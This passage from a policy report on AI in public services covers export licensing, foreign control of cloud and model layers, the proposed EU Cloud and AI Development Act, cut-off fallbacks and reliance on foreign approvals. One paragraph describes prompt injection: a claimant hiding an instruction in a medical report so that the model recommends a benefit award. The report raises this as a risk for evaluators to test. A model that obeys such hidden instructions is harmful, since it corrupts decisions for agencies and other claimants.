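| EU AI Act | No limit on a sale outside the EU | A new law |
| US export programme | The product could be part of a package that receives help | A finding that the sale would harm US national security |

Stopping people's benefits because they attended a protest would very likely count as social scoring in the EU, so a member state could not lawfully do it. A vendor in that state could still sell the product, and it might not have to notify anyone even if the foreign ministry described its plan in writing. The duty to notify under Article 5 applies only to cyber-surveillance items, and the vendor did not design this product mainly for covert surveillance. Under the Council's guidelines, surveillance can be covert if an authority diverts data to a purpose people do not know about,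 but that later use does not change the purpose for which the vendor designed the product.

Member states may also use national measures to control unlisted items on human-rights grounds. But these measures apply only to dual-use items, and it is doubtful whether benefits software has a military use.

The obvious reform is to base the duty to notify the authorities on what the exporter knows about the intended use, whatever the product's original purpose. The main objection is that almost any government database can serve repression, so companies might send the authorities too many notifications. But a duty that applies only when the exporter has positive knowledge of a repressive use would rarely affect an honest sale. Member states received only 320 applications for cyber-surveillance items in 2024, which suggests they could handle some more.

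### Conditions, shut-off or refusal

Under such a rule, the authority would have to decide what to do about the sale. Any conditions it sets are most useful if the vendor builds them into the software. The vendor could fix the list of facts that the score uses and require an independent auditor to approve additions. The software could also keep paying people while they are being checked, which would remove most of the punishment even if the ministry misused the score. An auditor with access to the logs would see that a single factor explained all 10,000 of the highest scores and could ask what it was.

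A determined ministry could copy the scores into a spreadsheet and add its list of protesters there. The exporting state can punish the vendor for breaking licence conditions, but it has little power over the ministry. Conditions therefore work best in countries with independent courts and auditors, where the risk is already lower.

A remote shut-off gives the exporter some power after delivery, but it only helps once somebody discovers the misuse. Switching off the whole system could also delay payments to 2 million people to protect 10,000, and the government could blame the foreign vendor for the hardship. A separate switch for the fraud score would be better, because payments would continue and the ministry would have to choose its checks at random. Even so, many honest governments would hesitate to buy software that a foreign company can disable.

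The authority should refuse the licence if the evidence of planned misuse is specific. For example, the tender might require a live link to police records of protests, or the interior ministry might plan to run the system. Without such evidence, refusal is harder to justify. The authority would be denying disabled claimants faster decisions because of a guess about how their government might use the system.

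### When another exporter will supply it

Exporters often object that a refused buyer will get the system another way. This is often plausible, since 36 countries export surveillance AI. It is even more plausible for a fraud score, because a small model can run on a laptop and the ministry could write its own.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the ministry would find an equally harmful substitute. Refusal then prevents only 20% of the expected harm. Selling with conditions prevents more than that if the conditions would stop half of the misuse, but less if they would stop only a tenth. The objection can therefore support a sale with conditions that work, but not an unconditional sale, which prevents none of the harm.

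A state may also refuse a sale because it does not want its companies to take part in repression, whatever other states do. Whether the buyer can find a substitute also depends partly on what other exporters decide. If every state allows sales because it expects the others to, the buyer has a wide choice of suppliers, which joint refusals could have narrowed. EU states share information about refusals so that they can consult one another about essentially identical sales, but this does not cover exporters in China or the United States.

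A substitute is also not always available immediately. If another supplier needs a year to install its system and the country votes in six months, refusal keeps the fraud score out of that election.

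## Deciding whether a foreign system may run a public service

Export rules do not protect a public service from the exporting state, so an importing state has to decide for itself, service by service, how much foreign control it can accept.

### A procedure for the importing state

Officials can begin by ranking the service twice, once by the harm an interruption would do and once by the harm a leak would do, because the two often differ. A register of women's shelters could go offline for a week with little damage, but a leak of one address could get someone killed. If software that prioritizes emergency calls fails, people can die within minutes. A benefits agency ranks fairly high on both scales, since claimants start to miss rent after a few weeks without a decision, and their files contain medical histories. The two harms also need different remedies, since adding a second supplier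 shortens an interruption but makes a leak more likely by giving another company access to the files.

The officials then identify every foreign layer that the service depends on and ask what foreign law can compel at each one. The table shows this analysis for the claims application, assuming that the model's developer and the cloud company are both American.

| Layer | What foreign law can compel | What reduces the risk |
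|---|---|---|
| Application, from a local vendor | Little, unless the vendor has a foreign owner | A check of ownership, and a copy of the source code held by a third party |
| Model, hosted by its developer | An export order can stop the service, and a court can demand stored data | A second model, or an open-weight model on local computers |
| Cloud, run by a US company | A cut-off, or disclosure of data that the company controls in any country | A local operator |
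| Chips, of US design | A stop to new deliveries and spare parts, but not to chips already installed | Spare machines |

The data rule in the cloud row comes from the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that American providers store abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work. A contract cannot override either law.

Encryption helps less than vendors often suggest. It protects stored files if the agency holds the keys, but a language model normally needs the plain text of a medical report to summarise it.

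The last step is a choice among four outcomes:

- Accept the system if a failure or leak would do little harm.
- Add conditions if the agency has a tested fallback and can remove the sensitive data.
- Require local running if a leak would be serious or a cut-off would do harm at once.
- Refuse if the harm would be serious and no arrangement reduces it enough.

Suppose the best open-weight model that the agency can run for the claims application wrongly refuses 1.5% of claims, compared with 0.8% for the hosted model. Local running would protect against a cut-off or a leak of medical details, which nobody can remove from a disability claim. But it would also cause 1,400 more wrongful refusals every year, while the leak or cut-off might never happen. With a gap that large, the agency should probably keep the hosted model under strict conditions and test open-weight models again each year. If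 the gap were 0.1 points, or 200 claims a year, local running would be easier to defend.

### The EU's proposal

The European Commission proposed a law containing much of this procedure on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US government cut off access to two Anthropic models. The Cloud and AI Development Act, COM(2026) 502, is now before the European Parliament and the Council. Its explanatory memorandum states that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

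The act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have equal say over it. On 24 November, heise online's *Cloud- und KI-Gesetz* (2026) reported that the rapporteurs, the members who lead the Parliament's work on the bill, had produced their draft position.

Article 29 would require each member state to carry out a risk assessment within a year of the act entering into force, and again every two years or whenever necessary. The state would have to identify public activities that use cloud services and "contribute to the preservation of public order". It would then choose a Union assurance level of 2, 3 or 4 for each activity, after considering how sensitive the data are and how unlawful foreign access or a disruption would affect public order. The European Commission would set the method and could impose a different level if it found the state's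 choice inadequate. Under Article 30, every other public body would have to use services at level 1 or above.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contain the tests for each level. A service must also meet the tests for every lower level.

| Level | Main tests | Foreign control of the provider | Protection against a foreign shut-off order | Who checks |
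|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has its legal seat in the EU. Computers and data stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise | Allowed | No specific test | The provider |
| 2 | Subcontractors, staff and technical support are also in the EU. Nobody may use data generated by the service to train foreign-operated AI | Allowed, with safeguards | The provider must show that it has prevented foreign disruption | An auditor |
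| 3 | Staff are EU citizens | Banned, except from approved countries | Strong, but foreign software is allowed with a migration plan | An auditor |
| 4 | The highest grade of cybersecurity certificate, where a scheme exists | Banned | Strongest, because foreigners may not control the software's development either | An auditor |

One of the Level 1 tests requires a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reports within 48 hours since 2021, so even this lowest level appears closed to cloud companies under Chinese control, although American companies could pass this test.

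A provider that wants recognition at level 1 assesses itself and publishes a statement of conformity. For the higher levels, it chooses and pays an independent auditor, whose fee may not depend on the result. It must also have the audit reviewed every year. A national authority then has 60 days to examine the evidence, and the other member states have 60 more to object. If none objects, recognition applies throughout the EU. Small and medium-sized companies skip the authority's examination at level 1.

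Even a level 4 service could wrongly refuse thousands of people, so the agency would still need the accuracy tests.

### How far the act covers AI models

Despite the act's name, its four levels grade cloud services, not AI models. The act addresses AI systems mainly in its purchasing rules. Article 32 covers the criteria for awarding contracts, Article 33 requires states to report on what they buy, and Article 37 lets the European Commission buy AI systems on behalf of national authorities.

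A model can still come under the levels indirectly. Cloud services include finished applications that customers use over a network, according to a November briefing from the European Parliament. If the vendor runs the claims application on its own servers and the agency logs in to use it, the vendor is probably a cloud provider. The model's developer is then a subcontractor, because it has a contract with the vendor and contributes to the service.

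That result depends on how the vendor buys the model. According to the European Commission, a company counts as a subcontractor only if it contracts directly with the cloud provider. If the vendor gets the model through a large cloud platform, the platform is the subcontractor, and the developer might avoid the tests that apply to subcontractors. Yet in June, businesses that used the Anthropic models through such platforms lost access along with everyone else. Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the tests to every company whose withdrawal would stop the service.

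The levels do not apply when an agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because it buys no cloud service. When a cloud provider supplies the model as part of its service, it is unclear whether the tests cover the model's weights. The tests cover software, which EU law defines as computer code, and weights are numbers that code uses. If weights count as software, a level 4 service could hardly include a model whose foreign developer controls its further development. Otherwise, a level 4 service could depend on a foreign model that nobody has examined.

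### Where the benefits agency would fall

If the benefits agency is in an EU member state, Article 29 covers its sector, because EU cybersecurity law lists central government among its sectors. It is harder to decide whether paying disability benefits contributes to public order, a phrase the act does not define. A state could argue that late payments cause hardship but not disorder, or that a state unable to support 200,000 disabled claimants a year has lost control of a basic function.

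The first reading is more likely because, according to the preamble, most public services would not need the highest levels. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), an Open Future report, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion write that about 70% of public activities would stay at level 1. They point out that the public order test comes first, so if an activity fails that test, the state never has to consider how sensitive its data is. The agency's medical files would not affect the decision unless the state had already concluded that benefits matter to public order.

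At level 1, the agency could keep its present arrangement by explicitly requiring that the model run abroad. An agency with a backlog and only 21 officials would be tempted to do so. At level 2 this would not work, because a public body can waive the rule on where data go but not the one on where the computers are. The developer would need a legal seat, computers and staff in the EU, and would have to show that no foreign government could interrupt the service.

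Level 2 is the lowest level that addresses what happened in June, and it would suit the agency better than level 1. But an American-controlled company may not be able to pass it honestly. A subsidiary in Dublin can promise to ignore an order from Washington, but its parent company could face criminal penalties if the subsidiary kept that promise. A strict auditor would reject most such companies, while a lenient one would accept their promise.

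### Approved countries, France and Britain

Article 18 would let the European Commission open level 3 to companies controlled from an approved country. The country must keep its market open to EU cloud services, give EU companies equal access to its public contracts, and have an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately. It must also be unable to force a provider to "degrade or disrupt service continuity" or to obey sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law.

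The United States would have trouble meeting the last condition after the June order. Britain has a data protection decision, and the European Commission discussed its plans with British officials before publishing them. But British ministers can impose sanctions and export controls that the EU has not adopted, so a strict reading of the condition might exclude Britain too. If the Commission reads the condition loosely enough to admit friendly countries, it will have more trouble explaining why the United States does not qualify.

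France already has a stricter national test. Its SecNumCloud certificate, which the state requires for some sensitive public data, limits non-EU shareholders of a cloud provider to 24% each and 39% together. These limits are easier to audit than a promise to resist foreign orders. The certificate is also an example of the separate national schemes that the European Commission warns could divide the EU market.

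The proposal came too early to be a response to the June suspension, but the suspension has made its purpose easier to explain. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament want the act to give Europe greater control over essential technologies. A European cloud alone would not provide that control. Ströbele Romero's *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (2026) observes that the European Commission is now concentrating on industrial uses of AI instead of developing highly capable European models. The act offers computing time to frontier projects involving at least three member states, but agencies cannot yet plan around the models those projects might produce.

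### Exceptions, moving and the 15 points

A public body may depart from the required level "on an exceptional basis and where duly justified". Article 30 lists three grounds:

- No recognised service can do the job, and no reasonable alternative exists.
- A similar tender within the past year attracted no suitable bids.
- Compliance would mean buying at "disproportionate cost".

The first ground does not apply if the buyer has artificially narrowed the tender to fit one product. The third sets no threshold for disproportionate cost. If a recognised service cost the benefits agency 30% more, a finance ministry and a data protection authority would probably disagree about whether that was disproportionate.

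If a risk assessment shows that a service must move to another cloud, the state has to complete the move "within a reasonable transition period that shall not exceed 12 months". Twelve months is a short time for an agency to choose a supplier, test the new system and run a trial, but it is far too long to help in an emergency like the June order, which took effect the same evening. If the act entered into force on 1 January 2028, the first assessments would be due a year later, and some services might not move until the start of 2030.

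Article 32 requires authorities buying innovative cloud services or AI systems to include an award criterion that gives credit for a bidder's contribution to the European cloud and AI industry, for example through software designed in the EU. The criterion must be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract". The preamble suggests a maximum of 15 points in 120, but that cap is not in the article.

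Even 15 points out of 120 for European value can decide a close contest. Suppose a foreign vendor earns 90 of the other 105 points and none for European value, while an EU vendor earns 78 and the full 15. The EU vendor wins by 93 to 90, despite scoring 12 points lower on everything else. If those 12 points reflect a higher rate of wrongful refusals, the preference for European vendors will cause more claimants to be wrongly refused. An agency can prevent this by requiring every bidder to meet a minimum standard of accuracy before any points are awarded.

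### Objections to the act

The critics disagree about whether the act does too little or too much. Warso and Irion argue that it would probably preserve the status quo, because level 2 still allows "sovereign" services from the large American cloud companies. According to the proposal's own preamble, foreign law can still reach these tailored versions. Ströbele Romero also finds that the act leaves room for US companies. The University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) reports a similar verdict from the university's Institute for Information Law, but Irion works at the institute, so this is hardly independent support.

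Warso and Irion also object that the tests ignore hardware, and that the European Commission, rather than an independent board, would settle disputes between states. A foreign government that wanted its companies admitted would then know to press the Commission. Warso and Irion propose that states use several suppliers by default, whereas the act only requires states to consider doing so.

*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the objections to the proposed act from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google. The European Parliament notes that most of those who call the proposal discriminatory are from outside the EU. These critics have an obvious commercial interest, but so do the European companies that would gain from the rules.

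The European Commission defends the act in its preamble by citing the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which allows restrictions that are necessary to protect public order. This is probably why the higher levels depend on public order. Warso and Irion would drop that threshold or define it broadly. Extending the strict levels to ordinary services would protect more people, but it would also make it harder for the EU to persuade a trade tribunal that each restriction was necessary. A definition that included large stores of health data and payments that people live on would cover the benefits agency and still be fairly easy to defend.

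The European Commission responds to concerns about fragmentation by saying that member states are already writing their own sovereignty rules, and that a single set would reduce the number a provider has to meet. This argument is convincing for a company that sells in ten EU countries, but it does not address the problem of an American company that cannot meet any of the stricter tests.

Even some supporters of the proposal worry about cost. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, welcomes the proposal but asks for "ambitious but proportionate" sovereignty requirements and less duplication with other laws. The European Commission accepts that public authorities and businesses will have direct costs and expects cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing to offset them. Those savings may appear across the EU over a decade, but an agency that has to move within 12 months would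 have to pay for the move first.

### Banning a system by name

Some governments have taken the quicker route of banning a company's products from government use. After the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, Taiwan told its government agencies not to use the company's products. In February, Australia ordered its departments to remove them from all government systems and devices, citing the amount of data they collect and the risk that a foreign government could demand it. The Czech Republic banned them from its public administration in July.

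A ban on a named AI product takes only days to adopt, and an IT department can enforce it by blocking an app and a web address. But it covers only products that officials can recognise. A local vendor could build its application on DeepSeek's published weights and sell it under another name, and an agency that never checked which model the application used would not know.

A ban can also be too broad. Sending files to a company's servers in China exposes them to Chinese law, but running that company's open-weight model locally does not. The Czech cybersecurity agency therefore exempted models that an organisation runs locally, without contact with DeepSeek's servers.

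Running a model locally does not remove every danger. In September 2025, CAISI, the US federal testing body, reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This weakness is in the model's weights, so it remains wherever the model runs. At the benefits agency, a claimant could exploit it by hiding an instruction in a medical report telling the model to recommend an award. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so a state should repeat such tests rather than rely on the old result. A good ban would therefore name the risk as well as the product, and list the evidence that would justify lifting the ban.

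### When the supplier is domestic

The Pentagon has raised a similar concern about an American company, Anthropic, which it designated a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

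The reasoning applies to any hosted model, because every provider can alter or withdraw the models it runs. A European company at level 4 could also refuse a ministry's instructions, go bankrupt or change its safety filter without notice, so a state that checks only a supplier's nationality will miss these risks.

Yet a supplier's power to refuse can also protect people. The vendor in the previous section would have done some good by refusing to let a welfare ministry load a list of protesters into its fraud score. A benefits agency can guard against sudden withdrawal without requiring the supplier to obey every instruction. Its contract could list the permitted uses, require notice of changes, and keep the service running for six months after either side ends the agreement.

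### Planning for a cut-off

At 200,000 claims a year, an 18-day cut-off like the one in June would leave about 9,900 claims waiting if officials could not work without the application, or about 8,200 if the 21 officials read files in full.

Even after the model returned, the backlog would last five years, because 21 officials using the application can decide about 201,600 claims a year, only 1,600 more than arrive. In the first year after the cut-off, claimants' total waiting time would be more than 30 times what it was during the 18 days. Clearing the backlog at ten minutes per file would take about 1,370 hours, or 65 hours of overtime for each official. This overtime would be cheap, and the agency should set aside the money for it in advance.

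It can also shorten the interruption. The table compares three fallbacks, using invented prices and assuming that an official costs €60,000 a year. The last column shows the number of claims waiting when the fallback starts.

| Fallback | Yearly cost | Quality | Time to switch | Claims waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted model, already tested | €73,000 | Similar overall, but it may fail different claimants | One day | 460 |
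| Open-weight model on the agency's own servers | €250,000 | Possibly lower, but the agency controls the version | Two days | 910 |
| 104 trained staff from other offices | €156,000 | As good as full reading by hand, if they practise | One week | 3,200 |

Keeping a contract and connection ready for the second model costs €50,000, and testing it against the experts' existing answers takes 600 hours. The open-weight reserve needs two engineers, 300 hours of testing and two servers, which together cost €600,000 and last five years. The staff reserve needs one week of practice per person each year, plus wages during a real cut-off. With 104 extra people, the agency would have the 125 officials it needs to read every file in full. Employing the extra people permanently would cost over €6 million a year.

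A second hosted model is the cheapest and fastest option, but it protects against the fewest events. It would keep running after an order against one company, but not after an order against every developer in that country or a failure of a cloud that both models use. The second provider should therefore come from a different country and run on a different cloud. That provider may also lack spare capacity if many customers switch to it on the same evening.

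An open-weight model would keep working through any of those orders, but the agency would need servers ready to run it. If it waited for a crisis before buying them, it could need months, and in some countries its supplier would need an American licence for the chips. Sharing the servers with other agencies would cut the cost, as long as they did not all need full capacity on the same day.

Trained staff are the only fallback that also works if the application itself is at fault or the agency does not know which part has failed. But their own offices will want them back, so a cut-off of several months would be much harder to cover than one of 18 days.

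For this agency, the best combination is probably a second hosted model and the staff reserve, at about €230,000 a year, or a little over €1 per claim. The agency should add the open-weight model once the yearly tests show that the gap in wrongful refusals is small. It might then run the open-weight model every day and keep the hosted one in reserve, which would also keep medical files in the country.

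Before an emergency, the agency needs permission for whichever fallback it chooses. If the licence for the claims application covers only one version of one model, switching to another during the emergency could be unlawful. The examiner should approve the main and reserve systems together. Every three months, the agency should then process one ordinary day's claims on the reserve system. It should also name an official who can order the switch without waiting for a minister.

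## Relying on another country's approval

The benefits agency now has to test a main system and a reserve, and agencies in other countries may be testing the same software. Few states have enough examiners to repeat all that work. They can avoid some of it through recognition, in which one state accepts another's test, certificate or approval in place of its own. Reliance is a broader term that also covers a state that gives weight to foreign evidence but makes its own decision.

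### Four degrees of reliance

| Option, from weakest to strongest | What the importing state still does | What must be equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Read a foreign report | Runs its own tests and decides | Very little, but the report must identify the version tested and explain the method |
| Accept foreign test results | Compares the results with its own limits and decides | The testers' competence and independence, and the people or files in the test |
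| Accept foreign testing bodies | Sets the standard that the body applies | The body's competence and independence, and test files that represent the importing state's population |
| Accept the foreign approval | Monitors the system in use | All of these, plus the standard itself and prompt access to later incident reports |

A state can accept another country's test results without accepting its standard. If an examiner abroad finds that the claims application wrongly refuses 0.8% of claims, a state with a 1% limit can use that result to approve the application, and a state with a 0.5% limit can use it to reject the application. If the certificate reports only a pass, the stricter state can't tell whether the application meets its limit.

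Accepting the foreign approval itself requires the most trust in the regulator that issued it, because nobody in the importing state checks the system again before an agency uses it. This makes incident reports especially important. If the foreign regulator finds a fault a year later and warns only its own agencies, the importing state will keep using a system that the regulator no longer trusts.

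### How medicines regulators do it

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on reliance for medicines, vaccines and medical devices in 2021. A regulator that relies on another's work remains responsible for its own decision. The guidance describes four routes to approving a product, each with more local work than the one before:

1. The regulator checks only that the product is the same one that the foreign authority assessed.
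2. It also confirms that the foreign conclusions apply in its own country.
3. It does a shortened review of the data, using the foreign authority's reports.
4. It assesses the product jointly with other regulators, who may divide up the work.

Every route includes a check that the product is the same as the one approved abroad. For a drug, this covers the ingredients, strength, manufacturing process and intended use. The second route exists because a medicine that is safe in one country may not be safe in another, where patients have different illnesses, take other drugs alongside it, or store it in a hotter climate. The manufacturer then has to supply evidence for the local conditions.

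WHO also advises regulators to publish a list of the foreign authorities they rely on and their reasons for choosing them. Regulators should get full assessment reports, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and preferably rely on the original assessment. Otherwise, three countries' approvals might all depend on one test. Reliance also requires staff skilled enough to recognise when a foreign conclusion does not fit local conditions.

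Relying on another country's approval can be quick. A WHO update from late 2025 reports that 41 national regulators had joined a scheme for registering diagnostic tests in this way, and that 38 products had gone through it in an average of 71 days. Those figures do not show whether the regulators caught the faults that mattered locally.

It is harder to show that an AI system is the same product another country approved. The claims application is the same product only if the model version, the vendor's instructions and the safety filters all match. Even then, a foreign approval that assumed officials would spend an hour on each file would not apply to an agency whose officials have ten minutes.

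### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on one another for decades. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies a new aircraft, and other authorities then "validate" that certificate, usually after a narrower review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) do this under an agreement in force since May 2011.

Boeing applied to both the FAA and EASA in June 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, a new version of an old design. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the European team concentrated on the main new features others had pointed out to it, such as the engines, and on differences between European and American rules. It accepted the FAA's work for much of the rest.

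The aircraft also had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. It acted on data from a single sensor that measures the angle of the airflow. Boeing had classed unintended activation as "major" rather than hazardous or catastrophic, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. EASA later found that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to it as new or critical. Both authorities approved the aircraft in March 2017.

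On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had given false readings, and flight software had repeatedly forced the nose down. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for this fault, and EASA adopted the order the same day. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Investigators wrote in their preliminary report that the crew had carried out the checklist for the fault and found that the manual control wheel did not work.

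| Date in March 2019 | Action |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China orders its airlines to stop flying the aircraft. The FAA announces that it is reviewing planned changes to MCAS |
| 12 March | EASA suspends all flights of the aircraft in Europe, including those of foreign airlines |
| 13 March | Canada bans the aircraft from its airspace, and the FAA grounds it in the United States |

China and other countries had accepted the FAA's certificate for the aircraft, but China grounded it two days before the FAA did. If the other authorities had been required to wait for the FAA, the aircraft would have flown for longer.

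EASA did its own review before letting the aircraft return. EASA (2020) put the effort at around 20 experts over around 20 months, or up to 33 years of work for one person. The agency ran its own flight and simulator tests and looked at the whole flight control system. It found that damage to a single bundle of wires could also force the nose down, so Boeing had to separate the wires. EASA also banned a type of high-precision approach because it was not satisfied that the aircraft could fly it safely after a sensor failure, and it got Boeing to agree to improve the sensor system further. It allowed flights to resume on 27 January 2021.

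EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had led to less and less European involvement in projects the FAA approved, and that this would change, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* described EASA's long list of follow-up work and its concerns about Boeing's 777X as early signs of that change.

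The agreement alone was not to blame, because a second examiner can miss a fault too. EASA's original review specifically covered the wiring rules, yet the aircraft entered service with wiring that violated them. In its second review, EASA still relied partly on tests by other authorities for one type of failure, because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

EASA looked most closely at what others had identified as new, so its review was weakest where Boeing had underestimated a danger. An examiner of AI systems who asks a vendor what has changed since the last version runs the same risk. Examiners would reduce this risk by spending part of every review on features they choose themselves, including ones the vendor calls minor.

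### Foreign testing bodies under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 39* sets out when a testing body outside the EU may do the work of a notified body under the AI Act. The EU must have an agreement with the body's country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, supports mutual recognition of test results from competent bodies wherever they are based, and cites the EU's commitments under world trade rules.

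This is the third option in the table on degrees of reliance, because the foreign body would apply EU requirements. The article does not make a foreign government's approval valid in the EU. It also covers few of the systems that public services use, because only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. If a biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, that assessor is a market surveillance authority. A Canadian body could therefore one day certify face recognition for a public hospital, but not for border control. It would have no role in approving the claims application, which the vendor assesses itself.

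The EU has been slow to appoint even domestic assessors, as the European Commission acknowledged when it proposed the Digital Omnibus. Foreign assessors could ease the shortage, but only after the EU negotiated an agreement and someone checked their competence.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. Ten members, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, cooperate in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their joint tests show that they are far from being able to accept one another's results.

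In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three standard tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. NIST, the US standards agency, says the aim was to learn how to test jointly, not to produce new results. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports a second exercise, on whether results change with the language of the test.

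*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third exercise, which involved every member except the United States. One part tested two models as agents, meaning they could use tools such as email and file search. The tasks checked whether the agents would help with fraud or leak private information. The institutes translated 156 tasks from English into eight other languages, and people judged the results.

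| Result | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tasks passed | About 46% | About 23% |
| Range across languages | About 33% to 57% | About 14% to 35% |

A state could easily misread these numbers. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, so a low score does not always mean that the agent was dangerous. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% is uncertain by about eight points in either direction, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Seah and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from such a small sample.

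Language still mattered in ways that testing only in English would not have shown. One model replied in the language of the task almost every time, but the other did so only about half the time in Telugu, a language of southern India. The institutes also tried using AI models as judges. One judge's verdicts differed from the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Both tended to be too lenient. An agency that accepts a foreign result therefore needs to know who or what marked the answers.

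The network has since published its first guidance on automated tests of language models. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the guidance as intended for organisations that assess AI for governments and businesses, among others. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. Recognition requires common methods, but they do not oblige anyone to accept a result. The guidance is also about testing models, whereas the benefits agency needs to test a whole application. In February 2026 AISI still listed how to test complete systems as an open question.

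### Agreements between governments

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises that the two countries will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, share more information, and explore coordinated evaluations. It does not commit either country to accept the other's test results.

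Sharing can also depend on a third government. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to give new models to AISI until the United States had tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

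AISI could not have insisted on access to Mythos 5.1 because, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, it has no legal power to make companies share models. A country that planned to rely on British tests would have had none for that model. It could not simply have relied on the American review instead, because the White House had not published its framework, so the country could not have judged whether the American standard was equivalent to its own.

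A national testing body may also lack independence. CAISI (2026), the US testing body, stated that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a national agency, but it is a reason to prefer results that a second country has repeated, especially when the developer is American.

### What the benefits agency can accept

Suppose that a neighbouring state has already approved the claims application and offers its certificate and full report.

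| What to check | Accept the foreign result? |
|---|---|
| Resistance to hacking, protection of stored files, reliable logs | Yes, for the same version and set-up |
| General reliability, such as recovery after an outage or a damaged file | Yes, for the same version and set-up |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in a medical report | Mostly, but try some attacks in the local language |
| Reading medical reports in the local language | No |
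| Applying the country's own benefit rules | No |
| Wrongful refusals overall and in each group of claimants | No |
| Whether officials catch the application's mistakes | No |

The error rate measured in one country cannot simply be applied to another, even if both share a language and similar rules, because the mix of claims may differ. Suppose the application wrongly refuses 0.4% of claims with typed medical reports and 3% of those with handwritten ones. In the neighbouring state, 10% of claims have handwritten reports, so the overall error rate is 0.66%, which is within a limit of 1%. If the share at home is 40%, the application wrongly refuses 1.44% of claims, or about 2,900 people a year, which is above the limit.

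The certificate would not show this, but the full report might. If it gives the error rate for each type of document, the agency can estimate its own rate in a few minutes and reject the application, or ask for typed reports, before paying for any tests. Even with a good estimate, the agency would still need the local test, because doctors' handwriting and the legal criteria may differ too.

The share of work saved depends on how much of the examination must be done locally. Suppose the checks on security and general reliability take 2,000 hours, and reading the foreign report and confirming that the product is the same takes 100. With the smallest accuracy test, which takes about 600 hours of experts' time, reliance cuts the total from 2,600 hours to 700. If the agency tests five groups of claimants separately, which takes about 3,000 hours, the total falls only from 5,000 to 3,100. Neighbouring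 states could save more by dividing the security work among themselves, as medicines regulators do in joint assessments.

The agency should accept the certificate only if the neighbouring regulator agrees to report serious incidents, failed re-tests and suspensions within a day or two. A suspension there should trigger an immediate check at home but not an automatic shutdown, since the application might have broken a rule that exists only in the neighbouring state. The agency also needs the power to suspend the application before the neighbouring regulator does, just as China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did.

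## How states come to share the same AI and the same errors

Accepting a neighbouring country's approval saves an agency work only if it buys the same product, so officials have good reason to choose what their neighbour chose. Other pressures also push governments toward depending on the same few models, though nobody intends that outcome.

### Why governments buy the same systems

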